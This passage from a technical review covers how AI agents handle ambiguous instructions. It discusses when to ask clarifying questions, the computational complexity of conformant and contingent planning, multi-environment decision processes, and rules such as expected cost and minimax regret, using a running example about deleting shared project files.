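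*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to drones in search-and-rescue tasks. An operator might say "pick up the medicine" without saying which box it is in, and the drone may not know whether it can fly through a patch of smoke. The drone first settles on a target, asking if necessary. It then works out the best path for every combination of passable and blocked obstacles, and looks for the least burdensome series of questions that leaves only one path. It stops asking about obstacles once every remaining combination leads to the same path.

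In simulation, a drone that never asked questions succeeded in 71 per cent of runs on simple scenarios and 40 per cent on complex ones. Asking about everything raised both figures to 100 per cent, and the selective method did the same with 56.8 per cent fewer questions. In a real-world test with three spoken commands, the drone that never asked succeeded on one. The other two methods succeeded on all three, with the exhaustive method averaging 2.7 questions and the selective one 1.3. Three commands are too few to say much about reliability, but the reduction in questions is similar to that in simulation.

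In longer conversations, an agent needs to plan several questions ahead. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CUP, a system that has at most five turns to find the one item a simulated user wants among 300. On each turn, it can either ask a question or propose an item. CUP simulates how the conversation might continue and favours questions that should reduce its uncertainty. Reducing uncertainty is a better guide here than it was for the project files, because each item the user might want calls for a different recommendation.

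With Qwen3-4B, CUP found the right film in 89.8 per cent of conversations, taking 3.9 turns on average. The best earlier method reached 67.3 per cent in 4.3 turns, and the language model without planning reached 32.7 per cent in 4.2. CUP's success rate fell to 76.5 per cent when it considered only one step at a time, and to 81.6 per cent when it looked ahead without measuring uncertainty.

### Wrong answers and leading questions

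CUP discards every item that contradicts an answer, so a single wrong reply can permanently eliminate the right item. The calculation for the project files also assumed that answers are true. Suppose instead that the user answers "Do you need to keep a copy?" wrongly with probability *e*. If the agent acts on the answer, the expected gain drops from 2 to 2 − 14*e*. The gain is 0.74 at an error rate of 9 per cent and zero at one in seven. At higher error rates, an agent that asks and believes the answer does worse than one that never asks.

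In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer for simulated users, 9 per cent of the users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Another 78 per cent of answers added details missing from the task. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. All four runs failed, but the agent succeeded on the original request when it asked nothing.

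The question in that case led users to state a requirement that did not help them. If the agent had checked the website first, it would have found only one year to choose from. PROUR might have made the same mistake, because it deals with uncertainty about the user before uncertainty about the world. Li and colleagues defend this order by arguing that what the agent needs to check may depend on what the user wants. That is often true, but a quick check before asking can rule out options that do not exist.

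Agents could also ask better questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, 53 per cent of their questions concerned something the user had already said, and only 24 per cent concerned a requirement the user had left out. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on mobile phones, finds that forcing a round of clarification raises their success rate but also leads them to ask more unnecessary questions.

Showing people complete plans and asking which they prefer can make questions easier to answer. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) shows that a robot that asks its operator to pick the best of *k* options loses nothing by offering only plans. For the project files, the agent could offer "move them to the archive" and "destroy every copy". But if the user wants neither, their choice will still point the agent to one of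 them.

An agent can also check an answer before relying on it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) presents a household agent that treats a user's correction as a claim that may be false, and decides whether to verify it by looking or by asking the speaker again. Checking would help if a user said "delete them, there's already a copy in the archive", because the agent can look in the archive. It helps less when a user answers carelessly about what they want, because the agent has no independent way to verify that.

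A true answer can also distract from the rest of the instruction. The experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026) includes recommendations that match what a participant has just said but break a firm requirement. One offers the self-installation the participant chose, but with delivery in two weeks when the deadline is one week. Agents can make the same mistake if they check a plan only against the latest answer.

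### Learning a goal from what a person does

An agent working alongside someone may not need to ask at all. In their second mode, the drones in Fang and colleagues' study infer a person's next task from position and direction of movement, without asking questions. The drone then joins in if the task needs two, and otherwise does something else. In physical tests, the drone's best guess was right 95 per cent of the time, and the pair finished in 20.6 seconds on average, compared with 27.6 when the drone ignored the person's intentions.

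*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that creates situations in which a person's next move will help reveal their goal. The person and the robot take turns cooking one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. If the robot suspects salad or stew, it fetches the remaining shared ingredients and leaves the next step to the person. The person then reveals the dish by putting the kale in the bowl for salad or the pan for stew.

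The robot looks a few moves ahead for points where different recipes call for different actions, and weighs the information it would get there against how useful its own moves are likely to be. In simulation, a meal took an average of 18.7 steps if nobody made a mistake. This robot and its partner needed 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7.0 for a robot that sought information more directly and 11.0 for one that acted on its current best guess. None of the robots asked questions. In two trials with a real robot, the method took one and three extra steps, while the alternatives took seven to ten.

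This approach changes what the person does as well as what the robot knows. Ghose and colleagues explain that when the robot does the steps common to many recipes, it leaves fewer of them for the person, who is then more likely to take a step that reveals the intended recipe. They argue that speech is not always possible and that a long series of questions is a burden, particularly for people with some disabilities. The robot's actions must also help make the meal, which limits how far it will go to get information.

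The low number of extra steps supports that reply on wasted effort, but it does not show whether people would mind. The main results come from simulated partners, and in the trials with a real robot the partner was one of the researchers. The method also assumes that the person's goal stays fixed. A cook who has not fully decided might make stew because the robot has already fetched the pan, and the robot would then record stew as the cook's goal even though it had influenced that choice.

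## How hard these planning problems are

To calculate the value of asking a question, an agent has to find the best plan for each possible answer. This is quick with three readings of the objective and five file actions, but larger problems take more work. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size.

| Class | What a program may use |
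|---|---|
| P | polynomial time |
| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed solution |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory and any amount of time |
| EXP | exponential time |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory |
| 2-EXP | doubly exponential time |

"Polynomial" means at most a fixed power of the length of the problem description, such as its square or cube. Each class includes the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

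The length of a problem's description depends on the encoding. A compact description lists facts and actions, while an explicit one lists every state and every transition between states. Twenty yes-or-no facts fit on one line but allow 1,048,576 states. A program that runs in time polynomial in the size of the explicit table can therefore take time exponential in the length of the compact description. Planners normally read compact descriptions, but much of the theory of decision processes uses explicit tables, so the same complexity class can mean different things in the two fields.

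### Where the exponentials come from

In *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, Rintanen (2004) completed the classification for compact descriptions by settling the hardest case. The problem is to decide whether some plan is certain to reach the goal, and each cell shows the complexity class for which this problem is complete.

| The agent observes | Known start, predictable actions | Several possible starts, predictable actions | Actions with several possible results |
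|---|---|---|---|
| everything | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXP |
| nothing | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| some facts | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

With a known start and predictable actions, the agent can always work out the current state without observing anything. The program has to remember only that state and the number of steps taken. A classical plan never has to visit a state twice, so with *n* facts it needs fewer than 2ⁿ actions, and an *n*-bit counter is enough. The program may run for exponential time, but it uses little memory.

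A conformant planner has to remember a set of states. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states, counting the empty set:

| Facts | States | Sets of states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

Storing a belief state can take one bit for each of the 2ⁿ states, so the memory needed grows exponentially. Plans can also get much longer. Haslum and Jonsson show in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that a solvable conformant problem always has a plan of at most 2^(2ⁿ) actions, because the actions between two visits to the same belief state can be removed.

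Rintanen shows that conformant planning needs this much memory by turning any computation with an exponentially long memory tape into a conformant planning problem. The planning problem has too few facts to describe the whole tape, so it describes one cell, and the agent does not know which one. The plan fails if it gets that cell's contents wrong, and since it could be any cell, a valid plan must get all of them right. The actions in this construction are all deterministic, so uncertainty about the initial state is enough to make the problem hard. EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE, so no algorithm can solve every conformant problem in polynomial memory.

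Branching also makes planning harder because it requires alternation, which means that an AND-OR search keeps switching between "some action" and "every observation". The problems solvable with alternation are exactly the class EXP if memory is polynomial, and exactly 2-EXP if memory is exponential. General contingent planning needs alternation as well as exponential memory for belief states, so it is 2-EXP-complete.

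If every action has only one possible result, the complexity of contingent planning drops from 2-EXP to EXPSPACE. Each starting state then follows one branch, so the belief states on different branches never contain more states in total than the agent started with.

Limiting the number of branches can make planning harder. In *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Bonet (2006) studied plans with at most *k* branch points on any path, for agents that can observe everything. Deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, although the unlimited version is only EXP-complete. Between branch points, the agent has to act as if it could see nothing, so the planner has to track belief states again.

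When no plan is certain to work, a conformant planner may also look for one that succeeds with at least a given probability, such as 0.9. Rintanen credits Madani, Hanks and Condon with proving that this problem is undecidable. A longer plan may always have a slightly better chance of success, and there is no general limit on length at which the search could stop. The proof relies on actions with random results. If only the starting state is random, the problem is decidable, because each action sequence maps every starting state to one final state, and a program can check all of the finitely many possible mappings.

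### When only the goal is unknown

Although the user's reading is a hidden fact, planning for an ambiguous instruction is easier than conformant planning in general if the agent knows the state of the files, its actions are predictable and it cannot ask questions. Its plan then has to satisfy the conjunction of the goals from every reading, which is a classical problem with a longer goal. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-complete because an instruction with only one reading is an ordinary classical problem.

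In Rintanen's hard cases, what an action does and whether the agent can take it depend on the hidden cell, so the planner has to track what might be true under each possibility. But in this problem, "delete" has the same effect whether the user meant R1 or R2, and the agent knows what is on the drive either way.

Giving the readings probabilities does not change the complexity class. Suppose R1, R2 and R3 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as before, and the agent needs a fixed sequence that is acceptable with probability at least 0.8. A program can solve a classical problem for each set of readings whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8. It finds "archive, delete" for the set containing R1 and R2. This takes more time than solving a single classical problem, but the program can reuse the same memory for each set.

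### Adding questions

Questions turn the problem into contingent planning, but it can still stay in PSPACE. Assume that the start is known, the actions are predictable, the user's reading does not change, and each answer is truthful and depends only on that reading. Let *m* be the number of readings on the list. The following procedure decides whether a plan exists from a world state *s* with candidate set *C*:

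1. Go through the world states *t* one at a time, skipping any that the agent cannot reach from *s* without asking a question. Checking this is a classical planning problem.
2. If *t* satisfies the goal of every reading in *C*, return "yes".
3. Otherwise, consider each question that the agent can ask in *t* and whose answer would rule out at least one reading. For each possible answer, run the whole procedure again from *t* with only the readings that fit the answer. If every answer leads to a "yes", return "yes".
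4. If no *t* leads to a "yes", return "no".

This covers every possible plan, because a contingent plan begins with a stretch of ordinary actions and then either ends or asks something.

At each level, the program stores a state, a candidate set and its place in the lists of questions and answers, which takes roughly *n* + *m* bits. Every useful answer removes at least one reading, so the procedure never goes more than *m* levels deep. The program finishes with one answer before it starts on the next, so it can use the same memory for both. In total, it needs about *m*(*n* + *m*) bits, plus polynomial memory for one classical problem at a time. The problem is therefore in PSPACE. ∎

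Bonet cites a theorem by Borodin that leads to the same conclusion. Polynomial memory is enough for an alternating computation that switches between "some" and "every" only polynomially many times. Here the number of switches is at most about 2*m*, but general contingent planning has no such limit.

For the project files, the procedure finds no state that satisfies all three readings. It then tries the question about keeping a copy and finds that one action is enough after either answer.

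Keeping the state and the candidate set separate saves a lot of work even in this small example. With six possible file states and seven non-empty candidate sets, there are 42 situations to consider. A general contingent planner would instead start from the 18 combinations of state and reading, which form 262,143 non-empty sets.

The list of readings doesn't have to be short. When Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agent doesn't know which of *n* features it may change, there are 2ⁿ possible readings. But if the agent has a fixed list of questions, it never needs to ask one twice, so the depth is at most the number of questions, and the program can store the answers instead of the candidate set.

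Planning for one known goal is EXP-complete when actions have several possible results and the agent can see the state of the world. It remains EXP-complete when the agent has a list of m possible readings of the goal instead. If n true-or-false variables describe the state, there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ pairs of a state and a set of remaining readings, and standard algorithms for fully observable planning take time polynomial in the number of pairs.

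### Lists of possible environments

Work on probabilistic models has produced similar results. In a Markov decision process, the agent can see the state, and each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities. In a multi-environment version, the agent has a list of such processes over the same states but does not know which one it is in, so it needs a single policy, or rule for choosing actions, that works in all of them. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives the examples of guessing a password, avoiding an obstacle whose position is unknown, and combining the opinions of experts who describe the same system differently.

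Readings differ in their goals, while these environments differ in how the world behaves, but the distinction matters little. For agents that see only part of the state, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that lists of different rewards, dynamics or starting states all give equivalent models.

Once an observation rules out an environment, no later observation can bring it back. Suilen (2024) calls this monotonic information gain in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*. Van der Vegt and colleagues use it in an algorithm that, like the procedure above, calls itself on ever smaller sets of environments. For models given as explicit tables, the next table shows how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1.

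| What the agent faces | Class |
|---|---|
| one known environment | P |
| a fixed number of possible environments | P |
| any number of possible environments | PSPACE-complete |
| general partial observability | EXP-complete |

With three environments, there are only seven candidate sets, so a program can go through them all. When the number of environments is not fixed, the list raises the complexity of planning from P to PSPACE. With a compact description, planning in a single visible environment is already EXP-complete, and adding a list of readings does not change that.

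The agent can sometimes learn enough from observations that make some possibilities more likely without ruling any out. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two versions of a card game. In the first, one card is missing from a pack of 52, and the agent can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before it names the missing one. Each new card it sees rules out one possibility. In the second, the pack contains an extra copy of one card, which the agent has to name. No single look rules anything out, but the card that turns up most often is probably the duplicate, and the agent can get as close to certainty as it wants by looking more times.

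Deciding whether a policy can get arbitrarily close to certainty in every environment is also PSPACE-complete, but takes polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed. The problem is undecidable under general partial observability. A user who sometimes answers wrongly is like the pack with the duplicate card if the errors are independent, but in practice a user who misunderstands a question may well misunderstand it again.

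A policy may be huge even when a program can decide in polynomial memory whether one exists. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct problems with 2*n* environments in which every successful policy has to distinguish at least 2ⁿ different histories, which is more than a million for 40 environments. If the possible readings of the objective are listed and actions are predictable, a plan needs at most one branch per reading, though each branch can still be exponentially long, as in classical planning.

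Brice and colleagues study agents that see only part of the state and have a limited number of steps. The goal is to find the policy with the best expected reward in the worst environment. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is with a single environment. The agent may have to choose at random, but a random choice among *n* deterministic policies is enough for *n* environments. In the project files example, an agent that cannot ask can toss a coin between a plan for R2 and a plan for R3. It then has an even chance of success under each, whereas any fixed plan fails under at least one.

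Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that small changes to the model can change the problem's complexity class. When the model is written out as explicit tables and the number of steps is limited, the multi-environment problem is NP-complete if both the results of actions and the observations are deterministic. But it can be PSPACE-complete even if the environments differ only in how they label states. The agent could identify the state at once if it knew which labelling applied. An agent that is unsure what a user means by certain words is in a similar position.

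### Helping a user who is also acting

Fern and colleagues model an assistant that cannot see the user's goal, and they call the model a hidden-goal decision process. They prove that choosing the assistant's actions is PSPACE-complete even if the world is predictable, again with explicit tables and a limited number of steps. Because the user's choices can be random, this problem is harder than the NP-complete one that Bovy and colleagues describe.

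In this proof, the hidden goal is one clause of a logical formula, and the user and the assistant take turns setting the formula's variables. The user chooses at random, so the assistant needs a good reply to every possible choice, which brings alternation back. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic assistance because the user's actions reveal nothing useful in time.

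Planning is sometimes easier in a restricted model where unsuitable help carries no penalty for the user. At each step the assistant suggests a helper action, such as a shortcut to a folder, and tries to get the user to accept as many suggestions as possible.

| User and world | Class |
|---|---|
| no further restrictions | PSPACE-complete |
| predictable world, at most *k* suitable actions at any point | NP-complete |
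| predictable world, one suitable action at any point | P |

The last two results are for minimising regret in the worst case, where regret is the number of suggestions that the user rejects.

A simple rule does well even in the PSPACE-complete case. The assistant suggests the action that suits the most remaining goals. If the user does something else, the only goals left are those that the user's action suits and the suggestion does not. The suggestion suited at least as many goals as the user's action, so at most half the goals are left. With 1,024 possible folders, the user rejects at most ten suggestions.

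The rule relies on bad suggestions being harmless. It would be a terrible rule for an agent acting alone on the project files, because "delete" suits two of the three readings but destroys the only copy under R2.

### What brings the full cost back

Uncertainty about the world can make these problems much harder. If the agent does not know which of 40 project folders already have an archive copy, there are more than a trillion possible starting states, and whether a deletion destroys the last copy depends on which one is the actual state. Problems of this kind are EXPSPACE-complete in general if the agent cannot observe anything, and 2-EXP-complete if it can observe some things and its actions may fail. Planning is much easier when the list of possible starting states is short. If actions are also predictable, the program can store one current state for each possible start, which takes only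 polynomial memory.

The higher complexity can also return if the reading depends on facts about the world. For example, the user might be able to mean R3 only if there is a contract. Checking for a contract then gives the agent information about the reading, so it has to track which readings are possible in which world states. If the reading depends on only one fixed fact, and that fact does not affect any action, checking it is like asking one more question, and the problem stays in PSPACE. If the reading depends on many hidden facts that the agent's actions can change, the argument for polynomial memory no longer works.

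The argument also assumes that the user's objective does not change. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that all the uncertainty in a multi-environment process is present at the start, whereas under general partial observability it can arise at any time. If the objective can change, a reading that the agent has ruled out can become possible again, so the agent may have to repeat a question, and the recursion has no fixed depth. Exponential time is still enough if the readings are listed and the agent can observe the state of the world, because the number of pairs of state and candidate set remains below 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ.

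### Worst cases and running times

These classes describe the hardest problems of each size, and many practical problems are far easier. T0, for example, can solve problems with enormous numbers of starting states when the conformant width is small. Much of the worst-case difficulty also comes from extremely long plans, and a plan of 2^(2ⁿ) actions would be useless for a task like tidying a shared drive. Haslum and Jonsson show that conformant planning drops to PSPACE if the plan may have only polynomially many actions, and Bonet reaches the same conclusion for plans with a limited number of branch points. Haslum and Jonsson also show that conformant planning drops to PSPACE, however uncertain the start, if actions are predictable and have no conditional effects.

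Van der Vegt and colleagues' recursive algorithm uses little memory, but it can be slow because it recomputes results instead of storing them. Their practical program, PAGE, uses more memory to save time. A policy that works for a set of environments also works for every subset, so PAGE stores only the largest sets it has solved. With limits of 30 minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory per problem, PAGE was faster in almost all cases than a method for general partially observable processes.

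A planner for ambiguous instructions can reuse results in the same way. "Archive, delete" covers both R1 and R2, so it still works if an answer rules out either one. Once the planner finds that no fixed sequence covers both R2 and R3, it can skip the search for any larger set that contains them.

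## Choosing a plan when no plan satisfies every reading

An agent cannot always ask before it acts, since the user may have left for the day while the shared drive fills up. The agent with the project files must then choose a plan it knows will fail under at least one reading, because R2 requires a surviving copy and R3 forbids one.

### Rules for choosing

Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the user meant reading *k*. For a plan π, let *s*ₖ(π) be 1 if the plan satisfies reading *k* and 0 otherwise. Let *c*ₖ(π) be the cost of the plan to a user who meant reading *k*, and let *b*ₖ be the cost of the best plan for that user. The regret of π under reading *k* is *c*ₖ(π) − *b*ₖ.

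| Rule | The agent chooses the plan that |
|---|---|
| most likely reading | meets the reading with the largest *p*ₖ |
| coverage | maximises Σₖ *s*ₖ(π) |
| probability of satisfaction | maximises Σₖ *p*ₖ *s*ₖ(π) |
| chance constraint | takes the fewest actions among plans with Σₖ *p*ₖ *s*ₖ(π) ≥ 1 − δ |
| expected cost | minimises Σₖ *p*ₖ *c*ₖ(π) |
| worst case | minimises maxₖ *c*ₖ(π) |
| minimax regret | minimises maxₖ [*c*ₖ(π) − *b*ₖ] |

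In the chance constraint, δ is the chosen limit on the probability of failure. Expected regret does not need its own row because it differs from expected cost by the same amount for every plan.

For the project files, suppose that each action costs 1, losing files that the user wanted costs 100, and leaving the task undone costs 20. Leaving an archive copy when the user wanted everything destroyed costs 10, since most of the job is done. This time, the probabilities are 0.4 for R1 (free the drive), 0.2 for R2 (end outside access but keep a copy) and 0.4 for R3 (destroy every copy). The best plan under each reading costs 1, so each regret below is the plan's cost minus 1.

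| Plan | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Regret under R3 | Probability of satisfaction | Expected regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no actions | 19 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| delete | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 20 | 100 |
| unpublish | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 16 | 20 |
| archive, delete | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.6 | 5 | 11 |

Maximising the probability of satisfaction selects "delete". A chance constraint with δ = 0.2 also selects "delete", but no plan meets the constraint with δ = 0.1. R1 and R3 are tied as the most likely reading, and "delete" satisfies both. "Delete" and "archive, delete" tie on coverage because each satisfies two readings. The three rules that use costs all select "archive, delete".

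The rules disagree because the first four treat all failures alike. "Archive, delete" fails under R3 by leaving a copy that the user can still shred, while "delete" fails under R2 by permanently destroying files. The first four rules ignore this difference, but they can be applied without estimating the damage.

The cost-based choice does not depend much on the exact numbers. "Delete" would have the lower expected regret only if the cost of losing wanted files were below 25. With that cost at 100 and R1 and R3 equally likely, "archive, delete" is better as long as the probability of R2 is above about 6 per cent.

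### Planning with uncertain specifications

A robot that learns a task by watching someone faces the same choice. If the teacher puts the dishes on the table before the cutlery, the order may be a coincidence or a rule. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give such a robot a list of possible rules with probabilities. They write each rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on a whole sequence of events, such as "never", "eventually" and "not until".

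A run of the task scores +1 for a formula it satisfies and −1 for one it does not. Shah and colleagues combine these scores in four ways:

- **Most likely** counts only the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage** adds up the scores of all the formulas.
- **Minimum regret** adds them up after weighting each by its probability.
- **Chance constrained** keeps the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, drops the others and adds up the weighted scores of those it kept.

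The name "minimum regret" is misleading because the criterion ignores the largest regret. If a run satisfies the right formula with probability *q*, its weighted score is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, so the criterion ranks runs by their average satisfaction. The name makes some sense if every failure is equally bad, because the criterion then minimises expected regret. For the project files, it gives "delete" 0.6 and "archive, delete" 0.2, so it picks "delete", whose largest regret is 100.

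Maximum coverage and minimum regret can favor different plans when formulas conflict. Suppose two formulas, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, forbid the agent to visit a place, and a third, with a probability of 0.8, requires a visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas, while minimum regret satisfies the probable one. Shah and colleagues recommend coverage when the formulas come from several experts, and minimum regret when a robot has inferred them from demonstrations. Another drawback of coverage for an ambiguous instruction is that it depends on how finely the readings are divided. If the candidate set listed R2 twice, once for a user who needs the files for an audit and once for one who needs them for a new project, "archive, delete" would win by three readings to two.

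#### Tracking several formulas at once

The current state of the table may not show whether the robot has obeyed a rule, because that can depend on what the robot did earlier. Shah and colleagues therefore turn each formula into an automaton, a machine whose state records what the formula still requires. They then combine the automata into a product automaton, whose state lists the state of each one.

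Their follow-up paper, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), has an example with a fork, a bowl and a plate. Under both readings, the robot must place the bowl and must never place the fork. Under the stricter reading, which has a probability of 0.3, it must also place the plate before the bowl. The product automaton under minimum regret looks like this:

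| What has happened | Looser reading (0.7) | Stricter reading (0.3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | undecided | undecided | 0 |
| plate placed | undecided | undecided | 0 |
| plate placed, then bowl | met | met | 1 |
| bowl placed first | met | failed | 0.4 |
| fork placed before the bowl | failed | failed | −1 |

The two automata have three and four states, which would allow 12 combinations, but only these five can occur. For instance, no run can meet the stricter reading and fail the looser one. In the worst case, the product grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

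The planner pairs each state of the product automaton with each state of the world to form an ordinary Markov decision process, so the robot can learn what to do by trial and error with standard methods. Because the automaton is predictable, the robot can also update its estimates for every automaton state after each physical action, which made learning faster and steadier.

#### Setting a table

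In the main test, a robot arm set a table with eight pieces. Three of them, a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl, had to be placed in that order because they form a stack. An earlier program had inferred 25 possible formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. Each piece is either in place or not, which gives 256 world states. The full product automaton has 3,025 states, so the planning problem had 256 × 3,025 = 774,400 states. The table below covers 20,000 simulated runs per criterion.

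| Criterion | Formulas kept | Automaton states | Runs that broke the order | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula left out the stacking order, so a robot that used it got the order wrong about half the time. On the real arm, this version failed in 8 of 20 runs, while the other three versions never failed.

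Shah and colleagues see a trade-off between risk, computation and creativity, by which they mean the variety of orders the robot uses. But only 6,720 orders are valid, so at least 3,495 of the orders the most-likely robot used were wrong. The comparison between the other rows is fairer. Minimum regret used fewer than half as many orders as the chance-constrained versions, and the follow-up paper acknowledges that trying to satisfy many formulas can over-constrain the task. In its remedy, the robot performs a run it is unsure about and asks the teacher whether it was acceptable.

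Dropping 21 of the 25 formulas made the automaton almost seven times smaller and added two failures in 20,000 runs. Even with δ = 0.3, which dropped the true formula, the robot rarely failed, presumably because the remaining formulas included the stacking order. This is encouraging for tasks whose readings mostly overlap, but it is weak evidence about R2 and R3, where satisfying one means failing the other.

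### Plans that survive an incomplete model

The probability of satisfaction also works when the agent knows the goal but not exactly what its actions do. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let a designer mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible. A gripper, for instance, may have a fault that allows it to lift only light balls. With *K* such marks there are 2ᴷ candidate models, and the robustness of a plan is the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal:

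*R*(π) = Σ Pr(*D*ᵢ), over all models *D*ᵢ in which π succeeds.

In one example, a plan has two actions, either of which may achieve the goal. The first works unless it needs a fact that is false, and the second works only if it has a certain effect. A third uncertainty, about an effect that does not matter to this plan, brings the number of possible models to eight. The plan fails in the two models where the first action needs the false fact and the second lacks the effect. If each uncertain condition or effect has a probability of 0.5, the plan's robustness, or probability of success, is 0.75. If the first action needs the false fact with probability 0.9 instead, robustness drops to 0.55.

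In this framework, an action whose preconditions are false changes nothing, and the plan continues. Without that rule, a backup action could never rescue a plan. The backup must differ from the original action, because a faulty gripper fails every time, and repeating a deletion doesn't change what a user who meant R2 wants.

Nguyen and colleagues prove in a later version of the paper that computing robustness is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. The difficulty comes from having 2ᴷ models that nobody has written out. When a candidate set lists its readings, a program can avoid this difficulty by checking a fixed plan against each reading in turn.

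One method for finding a robust plan turns each mark into a hidden fact, then uses a planner that searches for an action sequence that succeeds with at least a given probability. In one test, robots from five manufacturers loaded heavy containers. Each manufacturer's robots had a 0.7 chance of being unable to load them, so trying robots from all five succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

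| Required robustness | Actions in the plan | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 48 | 246 seconds |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 66 | 551 seconds |
| 0.9 | no such plan exists | |

Robustness requires extra actions, though the planner added some of them unnecessarily. It used robots from all five manufacturers even for a requirement of 0.4, when fewer would have been enough.

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) finds the most robust plan by starting with a required probability of 1 and lowering it in small steps until some plan meets it. For the project files, with steps of 0.1, the search would find nothing at 1 or 0.9 and would return "delete" at 0.8, regardless of what happens in the remaining 20 per cent of cases.

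### Minimising the largest regret

A designer may not have a short list of readings at all. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier consider an agent that knows only upper and lower limits on the reward for each action in each state. Any reward function within the limits could be the right one. The agent looks for the policy *f* that minimises

max over *r* and *g* of [ *V*ᵣ(*g*) − *V*ᵣ(*f*) ],

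where *V*ᵣ(*f*) is the value of *f* under the reward function *r*, and *g* is any other policy. This is like a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent then picks the reward function and the rival policy that make the agent's choice look worst. If the result is 11, no policy can beat the agent's by more than 11 under any reward function within the limits. No probabilities are needed for this guarantee.

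There are infinitely many reward functions to check, so the program adds them one at a time. It finds the best policy for the reward functions on its current list, looks for the one that causes that policy the most regret, and adds it to the list. For the project files, the search could go as follows:

| Readings on the list | Best plan for them | Reading with the most regret | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
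| none | delete, chosen arbitrarily | R2 | 100 |
| R2 | unpublish | R1 | 20 |
| R1, R2 | archive, delete | R3 | 11 |
| R1, R2, R3 | archive, delete | R3 | 11 |

The search stops when the opponent can no longer do better than a reading already on the list.

Finding the opponent's best reply is the slow step because the program has a 0-or-1 variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method is practical only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier also tried a shortcut that lets these variables take values between 0 and 1, and its average error was well under 10 per cent. Planning for the worst case is much faster because it requires solving only two linear programs.

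The slower method, minimising the largest regret, led to better decisions in tests where an agent could ask about the user's rewards. On 20 random problems, its policies had much lower true regret (the loss compared with the best policy for the user's real rewards) than policies chosen for the worst case. The agent found a policy it could prove optimal after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, even though most of the 50 rewards in each problem remained uncertain.

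### How one reading can decide everything

For the project files, the worst-case rule and minimax regret select the same plan because the lowest achievable cost is the same under every reading. Suppose we add a fourth reading, R4, in which the user wants to take back copies that outsiders have already downloaded. No action can do this, and failing costs 200. Under R4, doing nothing then costs 200, "delete" and "unpublish" cost 201, and "archive, delete" costs 202. Under the worst-case rule, the agent does nothing, because this saves one or two actions under a reading that it cannot satisfy.

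The plan "archive, delete" is still the minimax-regret choice, because its regret under R4 is only 2. According to Regan and Boutilier, the main advantage of regret is that it penalizes a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward function.

Regret does not help when the agent can satisfy the extreme reading. Suppose a user who meant R3 would owe a client 1,000 if any copy survived. The largest regret of "archive, delete" is then 1,001, and minimax regret switches to "delete", even if R3 has a probability of 0.001 and R2 has 0.333. With those probabilities, "delete" has an expected regret of 33.3, against 2 for "archive, delete". The agent would accept a one-in-three chance of destroying files that the user needs to guard against a reading that is almost certainly wrong.

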